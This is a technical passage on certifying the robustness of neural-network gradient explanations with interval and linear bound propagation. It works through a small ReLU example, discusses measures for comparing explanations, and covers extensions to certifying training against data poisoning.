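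$$v_i^L = \min_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}(x'), \qquad v_i^U = \max_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}(x').$$

The difference $v_i^U - v_i^L$ is the explanation width of feature $i$, and the box $E = [v^L, v^U]$ is the reachable set of explanations. Wicker and colleagues call an explanation $\delta$-input-robust if the width of each feature $i$ is at most $\delta_i$. The function $\mathcal{L}$ can be the loss or the score of any class.

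A network with a single hidden layer of two units is enough to see how this works:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At the input (1, 0.5), the units receive 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 2, and the gradient of the score is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). If both features can move by up to 0.1, $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so both units stay on, the gradient is (2, 0) everywhere in the box, and both widths are zero. If both features can move by up to 0.3, $x_1 - x_2$ can fall to 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, which switches the second unit off and leaves a gradient of (1, 1). The reachable set is then [1, 2] × [0, 1], and both widths are 1.

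The widths jump from 0 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, where a corner of the input box touches the line $x_1 = x_2$. On that line the second unit's input is zero, and a ReLU has no single slope at zero. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the Clarke gradient, which gives the ReLU every slope from 0 to 1 at zero. The network's gradients on the line then fill the segment between (1, 1) and (2, 0), which lies inside the same reachable set. In this network the convention matters only when $\varepsilon$ is exactly 0.25.

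The corners (1, 0) and (2, 1) belong to the reachable set, but no input produces them. Both entries of the gradient depend on the same unit, so when one falls by 1 the other rises by 1. A box records only the range of each entry, not how they change together.

Explanation width is related to max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the largest distance between the original explanation and the explanation of any input within a given radius. No entry can differ from its original value by more than its width, so a limit on the widths also limits max-sensitivity over the same inputs. Researchers can also estimate max-sensitivity by sampling, but this can miss the worst case. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, uses ten random inputs and acknowledges that the result is not a worst-case bound. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the second unit is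 off in only 1.4% of the input box. Ten random inputs would all miss that region 87% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero.

### A box of parameters

The definition for parameters keeps the input fixed and lets each weight $W$ take any value in $[W - \gamma|W|,\; W + \gamma|W|]$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, every weight can grow or shrink by up to 10%. Wicker and colleagues make the range proportional to the weight because weights can differ greatly in size. With a proportional range, a weight of zero cannot change, and no weight can change sign unless $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The widths and the reachable set have the same form as before, except that the minimum and maximum run over parameters.

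The example network has four weights in its hidden layer, each 1 or −1, and two output weights of 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the second unit receives at least 0.9 × 1 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it stays on. The gradient can still change because the backward pass multiplies by the weights. Its first entry is the sum of two products, each between 0.81 and 1.21, so it ranges from 1.62 to 2.42. Its second entry is the difference between two such products, so it ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. Both ranges have a width of 0.8. When only the input could change, the widths were zero until a unit could switch, but here even a tiny $\gamma$ makes them positive.

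An attacker might change the input and the parameters together. The second unit stays on if only the input moves, by up to 0.2, or if only the weights move, by up to 10%. If both move, the number it receives can fall to 0.9 × 0.8 − 1.1 × 0.7 = −0.05, which switches it off, and the reachable set grows to [0.81, 2.42] × [−0.4, 1.21]. Separate certificates for inputs and parameters therefore do not cover changes to both, but Wicker and colleagues' method can bound both changes jointly.

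### Checking the box for attacks

Deciding whether an attack could succeed also requires a measure of how much two explanations differ and a threshold $\tau$ for that measure. Wicker and colleagues mainly use the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over the features.

A targeted attack tries to produce a particular explanation $v^{\text{targ}}$ and succeeds if the error is at most $\tau$. To rule it out, one finds the point in the reachable set closest to the target and checks that its error is above $\tau$. The mean squared error has a separate term for each feature, so the closest point takes the target's value wherever that lies within the feature's range, and the nearer end of the range otherwise.

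Suppose the attacker wants the explanation (0, 1), which would hide the influence of $x_1$ and credit everything to $x_2$. If inputs can move by 0.3, the closest point in the reachable set is (1, 1), with an error of (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5. This is above a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$, so the attack provably cannot succeed. At $\tau = 0.6$ the check fails, and the attack can succeed, because some inputs in the box have the gradient (1, 1).

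An untargeted attack only tries to move the explanation far from the original gradient $v$, and succeeds if the error reaches $\tau$. The check therefore needs the farthest point in the reachable set, which takes whichever end of each range is farther from the original value:

$$v_i^{\text{cert}} = \begin{cases} v_i^L & \text{if } |v_i - v_i^L| > |v_i - v_i^U|, \\ v_i^U & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

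The farthest point from (2, 0) is (1, 1), with an error of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. The explanation is certified at $\tau = 1.2$ but not at $\tau = 0.8$. Wicker and colleagues' paper misprints this rule. The printed condition subtracts the upper limit from itself, so it never holds, and both branches give the upper limit. As printed, the rule would select (2, 1), with an error of 0.5, and would wrongly certify the explanation at $\tau = 0.8$.

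The unreachable corners of the box can make a check fail when no attack exists. If the target is (2, 1), the closest point in the box is the target itself, so the check fails at every threshold. But the network's two gradients, (2, 0) and (1, 1), both differ from the target by an error of 0.5, so no attack can succeed at $\tau = 0.3$. The limits on each entry are exact here, so the shape of the box alone causes the failure. For larger networks, the computed bounds are sound but not exact, and the wider box makes such failures more common.

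### The choice of measure

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten doesn't change the predicted classes, the ranking of features, or how the saliency map looks once scaled for display. But in the example, it changes the gradients (2, 0) and (1, 1) to (20, 0) and (10, 10), raising the error between them from 1 to 100. Dividing the scores by ten instead reduces the error to 0.01, low enough to certify the same fragile explanation at $\tau = 0.8$. A threshold on the raw gradient therefore means little unless the gradient's size is also known.

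Using the loss instead of the score can have the same effect. For a two-class network with a logistic output and the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient of the loss equals, up to sign, the gradient of the score times the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. If that probability is about 1% throughout the box, the squared error is about 10,000 times smaller than for the score.

Dombrowski and colleagues scaled each map to sum to one before comparing maps. They reported mean squared error, which they describe as an absolute measure, along with structural similarity and correlation, which are relative. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use the percentage change in each feature's importance, because different explanation methods produce values of very different sizes. Percentage change does not work for the example,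 where the second entry starts at zero. Dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the original gradient avoids this problem, but this relative error still counts a uniform brightening of the map as a change. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two gradients, ignores their lengths and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Change in the gradient | Mean squared error | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
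|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (20, 0) to (10, 10) | 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0) to (4, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the greatest disagreement. Doubling the gradient gives a larger mean squared error and a larger relative error than changing it from (2, 0) to (1, 1), although doubling leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

Cosine similarity also tends to follow the ranking of features more closely. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, compared three altered explanations at the same total absolute distance from the original. Rank correlation depends on how many pairs of features keep their order. The three explanations' rank correlations with the original differed drastically, and their cosine similarities reflected those differences. For example, the explanations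 (5, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1) are both at a total distance of 2 from (3, 2, 1), but only (2, 3, 1) changes the order of the features. It is further from the original by cosine similarity (0.93 against 0.98) but closer by mean squared error.

Wang and Kong also prove that higher cosine similarity goes with higher expected rank correlation, under assumptions that include non-negative importance values. This holds on average, so individual explanations can be exceptions. For example, the explanations (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) rank their two features in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is above 0.9999. A certificate for cosine similarity therefore does not guarantee that the top feature stays the same.

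*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines robustness as the lowest cosine similarity that any allowed change can cause. It also covers the inverse problem of finding how large a change can be before the similarity could fall below a chosen threshold. In the example network, with both features free to move by the same amount, that limit is 0.25 for any threshold between 0.71 and 1.

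Cosine similarity is harder to bound over a box because the length in its denominator depends on every feature. An appendix to Wicker and colleagues' paper suggests bounding the numerator and denominator separately, although the formulas there have minimum and maximum mixed up and omit the squares in the length. Ruling out a targeted attack requires bounding the highest similarity to the target, which is at most the largest possible dot product divided by the smallest possible length. For the target (0, 1), the largest dot product over the example's reachable set is 1, at points whose second entry is 1, and the smallest length is also 1, at (1, 0). The resulting bound of 1 rules out nothing, although the true maximum is 0.71.

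### Inputs that change the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the predicted label stays the same. Wicker and colleagues' definition has no such condition, so their box of inputs can include some that the network labels differently. Their box of parameters can also include settings that would ruin the network's accuracy, although they describe an attacker who wants to preserve it.

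This can determine whether an explanation counts as robust. Suppose the example network approves a loan when the score is above 1.7, so it approves the original applicant, whose score is 2. If both features can move by 0.3, the gradient becomes (1, 1) only where $x_2$ is greater than $x_1$. Neither feature can exceed 0.8 there, so the score stays below 1.6 and the network refuses the loan. Every approved applicant in the box therefore has the explanation (2, 0). No attack exists under Ghorbani and colleagues' definition, but both widths are still 1 under Wicker and colleagues' definition.

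The case for the narrower definition is that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour does, as Agarwal and colleagues argue. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes a similar point about limiting how fast an explanation can change near an input. Such a limit also applies to small input changes that alter the prediction, and the paper recommends making explanations as robust as they can be while remaining faithful.

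Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, go further and compare only inputs that receive nearly the same score for the predicted class, to measure weaknesses of the explanation method separately from those of the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. But their measure is an average over images from a generative network, so it gives no guarantee about the worst case.

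A network can give an altered input the same label as the original but reach that label differently. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on a two-class toy dataset and found altered inputs that kept their label but had internal representations resembling those of the other class. They therefore also measure how much the explanation changes relative to the change in these representations.

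Wicker and colleagues' definition is stricter for the same box and threshold, so a certificate that meets it also covers every input in the box on which the prediction stays the same. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have changed only where the prediction did. A separate certificate for the prediction can rule this out. In the loan example, if the features can move by at most 0.14, the score is at least 1.72 and the network approves every applicant in the box, so both definitions cover the same inputs.

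## Passing intervals through the forward and backward passes

Checking which units can switch is enough to find the reachable set of a network with two hidden units, but it is impractical for a network with thousands. Wicker and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through each step of the computation. Running it forward and then backward through the network gives a box that contains the reachable set and is usually larger than it.

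### From the input box to the output

An interval is easy to handle as a centre and a radius. For example, [0.7, 1.3] has centre 1 and radius 0.3. Suppose the weights are fixed and the numbers entering a layer have centres $z^\mu$ and radii $z^r$. The numbers that the layer's units receive then have

$$\zeta^\mu = W z^\mu + b, \qquad \zeta^r = |W|\, z^r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Absolute values appear because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction raises the sum, so no two contributions cancel.

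The example network is still $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at the input (1, 0.5). If the two features can each change by up to 0.3 in either direction, the inputs to the two ReLUs lie in the intervals [0.9, 2.1] and [−0.1, 1.1], which have centres 1.5 and 0.5 and radius 0.6.

The intervals next pass through the ReLU activation. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its lowest and highest outputs come from the two ends of the input interval. The units therefore output [0.9, 2.1] and [0, 1.1]. The same method works for any monotone activation, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. For an activation that rises and falls a limited number of times, Wicker and colleagues suggest splitting it at its peaks and troughs and checking each piece.

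Adding the two outputs gives a score between 0.9 and 3.2, but the true range is 1.4 to 2.6. A score of 0.9 would require the first unit to be at its lowest and the second to be off. But the first unit is at its lowest only at (0.7, 0.2), where the second unit receives 0.5 and is on. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the two units as if they varied independently.

### Multiplying two intervals

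When the parameters can also change, each layer multiplies a matrix of intervals by a vector of intervals. The backward pass can involve such products even when the weights are fixed, because it multiplies the range of each activation's slope by the range of the gradient arriving from the layer above. Wicker and colleagues use a rule that handles both uncertain factors at once. If the matrices $A$ and $B$ have centres $A^\mu$ and $B^\mu$ and radii $A^r$ and $B^r$, then every possible product satisfies

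$$\left|AB - A^\mu B^\mu\right| \;\le\; |A^\mu|\,B^r + A^r\,|B^\mu| + A^r B^r,$$

entry by entry.

The proof is short. Write $A = A^\mu + S$ and $B = B^\mu + T$, where no entry of $S$ or $T$ exceeds the matching radius in size. Multiplying out gives

$$AB = A^\mu B^\mu + A^\mu T + S B^\mu + S T.$$

The last three terms are at most $|A^\mu|B^r$, $A^r|B^\mu|$ and $A^rB^r$ in size, so their sum is within the stated limit.

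The rule is sound, but it is not always exact. For [0.9, 1.1] times [0.9, 1.1], the smallest and largest products are 0.81 and 1.21. The rule starts from the centre 1 and allows a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21, which gives [0.79, 1.21]. The upper limit is exact because all three terms can reach their maximum together. The lower limit is too low because the smallest product occurs when both factors fall by 0.1, and the product of those two changes is +0.01, which the rule subtracts instead of adding.

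Wicker and colleagues state that the rule is exact except when one interval is centred at zero and the other is not. This is the wrong way round. Neither interval in the example is centred at zero, and the rule is loose. If the first interval is [−0.1, 0.1] instead, the rule gives [−0.11, 0.11], which is exactly right. For two single numbers $a$ and $b$, one end of the interval is always exact, and the other is too wide by

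$$2\min\left(a^r b^r,\; |a^\mu|\, b^r,\; a^r\,|b^\mu|\right).$$

This is zero only if one factor is known exactly or one interval is centred at zero. The error in the claim does not affect any certificate, because the rule never produces an interval that is too narrow.

The width that the rule gives is at most one and a half times the true width. The worst case is a product such as [0, 2] times [0, 2], where the true range is [0, 4] and the rule gives [−2, 4]. In a matrix product, the excess widths of the separate terms add up, but the same limit applies to each entry.

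Computing all four products of the intervals' endpoints and keeping the smallest and largest would remove the excess. Wicker and colleagues prefer the looser rule during training because selecting the smallest and largest products for each element makes the bounds harder to optimise with standard software. They recommend the four products as a small improvement when certifying a finished network.

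### The slope of each activation

The backward pass needs the derivative of each activation, and the forward intervals determine its range. For a ReLU there are three cases:

$$\sigma'(\zeta) \in \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if the whole interval is above zero,} \\ \{0\} & \text{if the whole interval is below zero,} \\ [0, 1] & \text{if the interval contains zero.} \end{cases}$$

In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first unit has slope 1 and the second has the slope interval [0, 1]. Away from the kink, the slope of an undecided ReLU is either 0 or 1, but the interval also includes every value in between. For fixed weights, these extra values don't change the range of a gradient entry that depends on a single undecided unit, because the extremes occur at slopes 0 and 1.

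The slope of a softplus never decreases either, so its values at the two ends of the interval are again enough to bound it. With sharpness $\beta = 1$, the slope of the second unit would lie between 0.48 and 0.75. The first unit's slope would no longer be constant, but both explanation widths would fall from 1 to 0.46. This also illustrates why smoother activations help, though the softplus network is a different function from the original.

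Monotone activations do not always have monotone slopes. The slope of a sigmoid is highest at zero, where it is 0.25, and falls on both sides. If the input to a sigmoid unit lies in [−1, 2], the slopes at the two ends are 0.20 and 0.10, and a bound built from these two values alone would miss the peak. A sound method has to include the peak whenever the interval contains zero.

### The gradient at the output

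If the explanation concerns the score of one class, the backward pass starts with exact values, 1 for that score and 0 for every other. If it concerns the loss, the starting gradient depends on the output, which is an interval, so the gradient is an interval too.

For the squared error $(\hat y - y)^2$, the derivative is $2(\hat y - y)$, which increases with the output $\hat y$. If the output is in [1.2, 2.8] and the target $y$ is 3, the starting gradient is therefore in [−3.6, −0.4].

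Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The softmax function converts the scores $s_i$ to probabilities $p_i$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is

$$p_i - y_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probability of a class is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and all other scores are at their upper limits. Suppose there are two classes, with scores in [2, 3] and [0, 1]. The probability of the first class then lies between 0.73 and 0.95. If that class is correct, the starting gradient is [−0.27, −0.05] for the first score and [0.05, 0.27] for the second.

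Wicker and colleagues' notation for this step suggests evaluating the derivative twice, once with every output at its lower limit and once with every output at its upper limit. Read literally, that would be unsound here, because both evaluations give a probability of 0.88 and the interval would have no width.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) and *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) correctly pair lower limits with upper limits, but their printed formulas need one correction. In the sum, the term for the class itself should always be $e^0 = 1$, but the formulas use different limits for the same score in that term. In the example, this would give a range of 0.32 to 2.39 for a probability, which is sound but far too wide.

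### Back to the input

From the output, the procedure follows the ordinary backward pass, which takes two steps per layer:

$$g^{(k)} = \sigma'(\zeta^{(k)}) \odot d^{(k)}, \qquad d^{(k-1)} = (W^{(k)})^\top g^{(k)}.$$

Every quantity here can be an interval. The limits of the unit-by-unit product are the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints. For the matrix product, either the centre-and-radius rule or the exact products can be used. The last vector, $d^{(0)}$, contains the certified limits on the input gradient, and the certified explanation width is the upper limit minus the lower limit.

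With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and fixed weights, the incoming gradient is 1 for both hidden units. Multiplying by the slopes gives 1 for the first unit and [0, 1] for the second. The first feature enters both units with weight 1, so its gradient lies in 1 + [0, 1] = [1, 2]. The second feature enters the second unit with weight −1, so its gradient lies in 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1]. These intervals match the true reachable set exactly, even though the interval for the score was too wide, because the forward pass only has to establish whether each unit can switch, and it did so correctly here.

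If the input is fixed and every weight can change by up to 10%, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Both units stay on, and the gradients arriving at them lie in [0.9, 1.1]. Multiplying these gradients by the transposed hidden weights gives the true ranges again with exact products, and slightly wider ranges with the centre-and-radius rule.

| Feature | Original gradient | Exact products | Centre-and-radius rule |
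|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | [1.62, 2.42] | [1.58, 2.42] |
| $x_2$ | 0 | [−0.40, 0.40] | [−0.42, 0.42] |

The bounds certify the ranking of the features but not the sign of the second feature's gradient. The first gradient is always at least 1.62 and the second never exceeds 0.40 in size, so the first feature always ranks higher. The score rises with $x_2$ in some networks within 10% of the original and falls in others.

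The formula for the backward step in Wicker and colleagues' paper contains three notation errors, so implementing it as printed gives wrong results. It multiplies the incoming gradient entry by entry where it should sum over the units, as multiplying by the transposed weight matrix does. It also assigns the largest product to the lower limit and the smallest to the upper limit, and one of the four products it lists multiplies the two ends of the incoming gradient by each other. For [1, 2] times [3, 4], the printed rule gives a lower limit of 6 and an upper limit of 2, but the correct interval is [3, 8]. The intended method is clear from the paper's description, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) sets out the step correctly.

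### Where the extra width comes from

Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each quantity and ignores how the quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies in [1, 2], interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1] for x − x, even though x − x is always zero.

This happens in the example network if we explain the loss instead of the score. Let each feature move by up to 0.2, so that both units stay on and the gradient of the score is (2, 0) throughout the box. With squared error and a target of 3, the backward pass starts with the interval [−3.6, −0.4] for the gradient of the loss with respect to the score, and each unit receives a copy of it. The loss gradient for the second feature is one copy minus the other. This difference is always zero, but the interval method gives [−3.2, 3.2].

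The order of the multiplications matters here. Multiplying the weights and slopes together first, starting at the input, gives (2, 0), and multiplying that by the starting gradient gives exactly zero for the second feature. Sosnin and colleagues point out in their work on data poisoning that products of interval matrices can have very different widths depending on the order of multiplication, a problem that ordinary matrix products do not have.

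Dependence between units has a similar effect. Suppose the example network gains a third unit, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The second and third units now sum to $x_1 - x_2$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$ for every $t$. The network therefore computes $2x_1$ throughout the box, and its gradient is always (2, 0). But with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, both the second and the third unit are undecided, and the interval method allows both to be on or both to be off. It returns [1, 3] for the first feature and [−1, 1] for the second, so each interval has a width of 2 even though the explanation is the same everywhere in the box.

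The problem gets worse with depth. For example, a layer might output the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with biases large enough to keep every unit on. Two such layers in a row double each original input, apart from the biases, so an input radius of 0.01 becomes 0.02. The interval method doubles the radius at each layer and gives 0.04. After ten layers, its intervals are 32 times too wide. Trained networks are less regular, but Sosnin and colleagues also say the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

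With fixed weights, extra width in the forward pass does not widen the bounds on the gradient of a ReLU network's score until it makes a unit look undecided, and then the bounds can widen sharply. If the example network's inputs move by 0.17 and its weights by 10%, the second unit receives at least 0.01, so it is always on. But the centre-and-radius rule puts its lower limit at −0.024, so the backward pass has to use a slope of [0, 1]. This excess of 0.034 doubles the width of each feature's gradient, from 0.80 to 1.61, even if all later products are exact.

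### Cost and permitted networks

Wicker and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. This is consistent with the arithmetic when the weights are fixed and multiplying by them takes most of the time. Each layer then needs one product for the centres and one for the radii in both the forward and backward passes, or four in total. If the weights can change as well, the centre-and-radius rule as written needs four matrix products in each direction, which agrees with the later estimate in *Abstract Gradient Training* of about four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass.

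The method needs little computation, which allowed Wicker and colleagues to certify convolutional networks with over half a million parameters, a size they describe as infeasible for exact solvers. Convolutional layers slide a small set of weights across an image. The method works on them because, like fully connected layers, they are affine, meaning they only multiply by weights and add biases.

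The published method does not cover pooling or batch normalisation. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, and the backward pass sends the gradient to the position that held it. If intervals in the patch overlap, more than one position may hold the largest value. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's values by their average and spread over a batch of inputs, so during training each input's result depends on the others. The mathematics would allow the method to include average pooling, which is affine, and batch normalisation after training, which is also affine because the average and spread are then fixed.

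Adding more layer types would not by itself make the method work on large networks. Wicker and colleagues say their method cannot scale to architectures such as VGG-16, because the bounds accumulate too much approximation error to certify anything useful. Dombrowski and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on VGG-16, among other networks, so part of the evidence that explanations are fragile comes from a network this method cannot certify.

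### Following gradients through training

Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights. Abstract Gradient Training (2025) extends the interval calculation to training. It produces a box containing every set of parameters that training could reach if someone altered, removed or replaced a limited number of training examples.

The extra ingredient is the gradient with respect to the weights, which combines a result from each pass:

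$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^{(k)}} = g^{(k)} \left(z^{(k-1)}\right)^\top.$$

At each step, the method bounds this gradient for every example in the batch, then bounds the average over the altered batches that the adversary could produce. If the average lies in $[\Delta_L, \Delta_U]$ and the learning rate is $\alpha$, the box of parameters changes from $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$ to

$$[\theta_L - \alpha \Delta_U,\;\; \theta_U - \alpha \Delta_L].$$

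Suppose a single parameter starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and a batch of four examples has gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6. Ordinary training subtracts a tenth of the average gradient and moves the parameter to 0.7. If someone may remove one example, removing the one with the smallest gradient raises the average to 3.67, and removing the one with the largest lowers it to 2. The parameter then lies between 0.63 and 0.8. At the next step, the gradients are intervals even for untouched examples, because the parameter is now an interval.

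The removal that raises one parameter most may not be the removal that raises another most. The box allows both extremes together, although no single altered dataset produces them. If the adversary can replace an example with an arbitrary new one, training has to cap every entry of each example's gradient, because the new example's gradient could otherwise be as large as the adversary likes. The guarantees also assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay the same.

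The update itself adds width because interval arithmetic treats the parameter and its gradient as if they varied independently, as it does with the two copies when an interval is subtracted from itself. Suppose a loss has a gradient equal to the parameter $\theta$, so a step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. If $\theta$ lies in [0.6, 0.8], the true range after the step is [0.54, 0.72], but the interval update gives [0.52, 0.74]. The interval grows by 10% when it should shrink by 10%, and the error compounds over hundreds of steps.

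Sosnin and colleagues measured the total excess on a toy problem with 128 training examples and a 10-parameter model, where an adversary could flip one label. The widths of the parameter intervals added up to 339.7 with interval propagation, against 15.3 with an exact solver. They describe interval propagation as extremely loose with so little data. It gives tighter results with larger batches, where a few altered examples change the average less, and with shorter training.

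The results on larger datasets are more useful but uneven. For a network with 50 hidden units that predicted household electricity use, the limits on the error remained informative even when the adversary could slightly alter every training example. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, a method that trains 3,000 separate models gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every setting, but it took about 20 hours rather than a few seconds.

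Another experiment started with a classifier of retinal scans, trained with the method that Wicker and colleagues built on their explanation bounds, and fine-tuned its last layer to recognise a new disease. In each batch, about 600 of the 3,000 scans showing that disease had to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original classifier.

In their work on privacy, Wicker and colleagues used the same technique to find predictions that would stay the same if a certain number of people's data were added to or removed from the training set. Training took two to four times as long as usual. In one case, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to help classify film reviews as positive or negative. Training took about 55 seconds with the bounds and 25 without, accuracy was close to 80%, and they could certify some predictions against adding or removing up to 50 people's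 data.

In this experiment, GPT-2 first turned each review into a list of 768 numbers. The method then bounded the training of a small network with 100 hidden units, so no intervals passed through GPT-2 itself. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) also train only a classifier on top of a fixed language model, but they use newer language models. They bound how much worse a model can be expected to perform on new data than on its training data. Their guarantees are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones, but the parameter box still becomes looser with more layers and longer training.

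These papers, all co-authored by Wicker, use the bounds to certify predictions and losses. The final box of parameters could also serve as the parameter box in an explanation certificate. Passing this box forward and backward for a given input would bound the explanations of every network that the altered training data could have produced.

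## Tighter bounds on the gradient and what they cost

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the dependence between quantities that interval arithmetic ignores. It bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of earlier quantities, and substitutes numbers only at the end.

The earlier example used the network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 0.5), with each feature free to move by up to 0.3. The difference $t = x_1 - x_2$ lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. Over that range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ lies between the line $t$ and the line joining its two end values, $0.917t + 0.092$. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ gives a lower limit of $2x_1$ on the score and an upper limit of $1.917x_1 + 0.083x_2 + 0.092$. These limits put the score between 1.4 and 2.65 for all allowed inputs. The true range is 1.4 to 2.6, and interval arithmetic gave 0.9 to 3.2.

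### The backward pass as a second graph

Verifiers already used linear limits on the outputs of networks when Shi and colleagues applied them to gradients. They treat the backward pass as a continuation of the forward computation. For a network with $K$ layers, the added steps are

$$J^{(K)} = W^{(K)}, \qquad J^{(k)} = J^{(k+1)}\,\Delta^{(k)}\,W^{(k)},$$

where $\Delta^{(k)}$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each unit in layer $k$. The final matrix $J^{(1)}$ has one row per class, and each row is the input gradient of that class's score. The forward pass supplies the range of each slope.

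The gradient does not exist at a kink, so Shi and colleagues use the Clarke Jacobian, which extends the Clarke gradient of a single ReLU to the whole network. At each point, this Jacobian is the set of all limits of the gradient as one approaches that point through points where the gradient exists, together with everything between those limits.

Multiplying the slopes of separate units can give too large a set if several units switch at the same place. In the three-unit network from the previous section, it allows the first entry of the gradient to range from 1 to 3 on the line $x_1 = x_2$, although the true value is always 2. The resulting bound is looser but still sound.

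The added graph contains a new nonlinear step, the product of a unit's slope $s$ and the gradient $g$ arriving from above. If the unit is undecided, $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the sign of $g$ is known, the product lies between 0 and $g$, and both limits are already linear. Otherwise $g$ lies in some interval $[L, U]$ that contains zero, and Shi and colleagues use

$$\frac{L\,(U-g)}{U-L} \;\le\; s\,g \;\le\; \frac{U\,(g-L)}{U-L}.$$

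They prove that no other linear limits are tighter. If $g$ lies in [−1, 1], the gap between the two lines is 1, whereas constant limits of −1 and 1 leave a gap of 2.

Linear limits help most when several terms depend on the same gradient $g$. Suppose an undecided unit and an always-on unit both feed one later unit with weight 1, so both receive the same $g$ in [−1, 1]. If a feature enters the undecided unit with weight 1 and the always-on unit with weight −1, the feature's gradient is $sg - g$, where $s$ is the undecided unit's slope. This gradient ranges from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of $g$ as independent and gives [−2, 2]. The linear limits are $-(1+g)/2$ and $(1-g)/2$, which give exactly [−1, 1].

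RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) also bounds the Jacobian layer by layer. Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is a special case of their method in which it uses constant limits whenever the sign of $g$ is unknown.

### The size of a gradient and the change in each feature

Shi and colleagues wanted to bound the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, within a given region. If the size of an input change is the largest change in any feature, the constant for a single score is the largest value over the box of

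$$|v_1| + |v_2| + \dots + |v_n|,$$

where $v$ is the input gradient. This sum is a norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size.

A limit on the gradient's norm only loosely limits how far an explanation can change. The example network's gradients, (2, 0) and (1, 1), both have a norm of 2, yet the explanation changes from one feature to both. If we know only that the norm is at most 2, each entry could be anywhere from −2 to 2, a width of 4, while the true width is 1. The local Lipschitz bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) therefore do not directly certify an explanation, even though they can come close to the exact norm in a very small region.

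The method of Shi and colleagues computes a lower and an upper limit on every entry of the gradient before it bounds the norm. The difference between an entry's two limits is a certified explanation width. In the example, the limits for the two entries are [1, 2] and [0, 1]. Adding the largest magnitudes would give a bound of 3 on the norm, but the linear limits represent the entries as $1 + s$ and $1 - s$, whose sum is exactly 2.

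Shi and colleagues used the bounds on individual gradient entries to check whether a network's confidence that a person has a high income always rises with a given feature. The network had four layers, with 512 units in each hidden layer. They took 100 people from the test set and let one feature at a time vary over its whole range in the data. They proved the gradient for hours worked per week stayed positive for 98 people, compared with 95 using RecurJac. The figures were 40 and 32 for age, and 5 and 0 for capital gains.

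Each of these proofs certifies the sign of one feature's explanation, but only while all other features stay fixed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity for capital gains and losses. The low counts do not establish this, because the bounds may have been too loose to prove monotonicity where it exists.

### Splitting undecided units

Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem into cases. It picks an undecided unit, computes one set of bounds with the unit on and another with it off, and keeps the worse result. It then splits another unit in whichever case has the loosest bound. The bounds are sound even if the search stops early, so the user can decide how long to spend tightening them.

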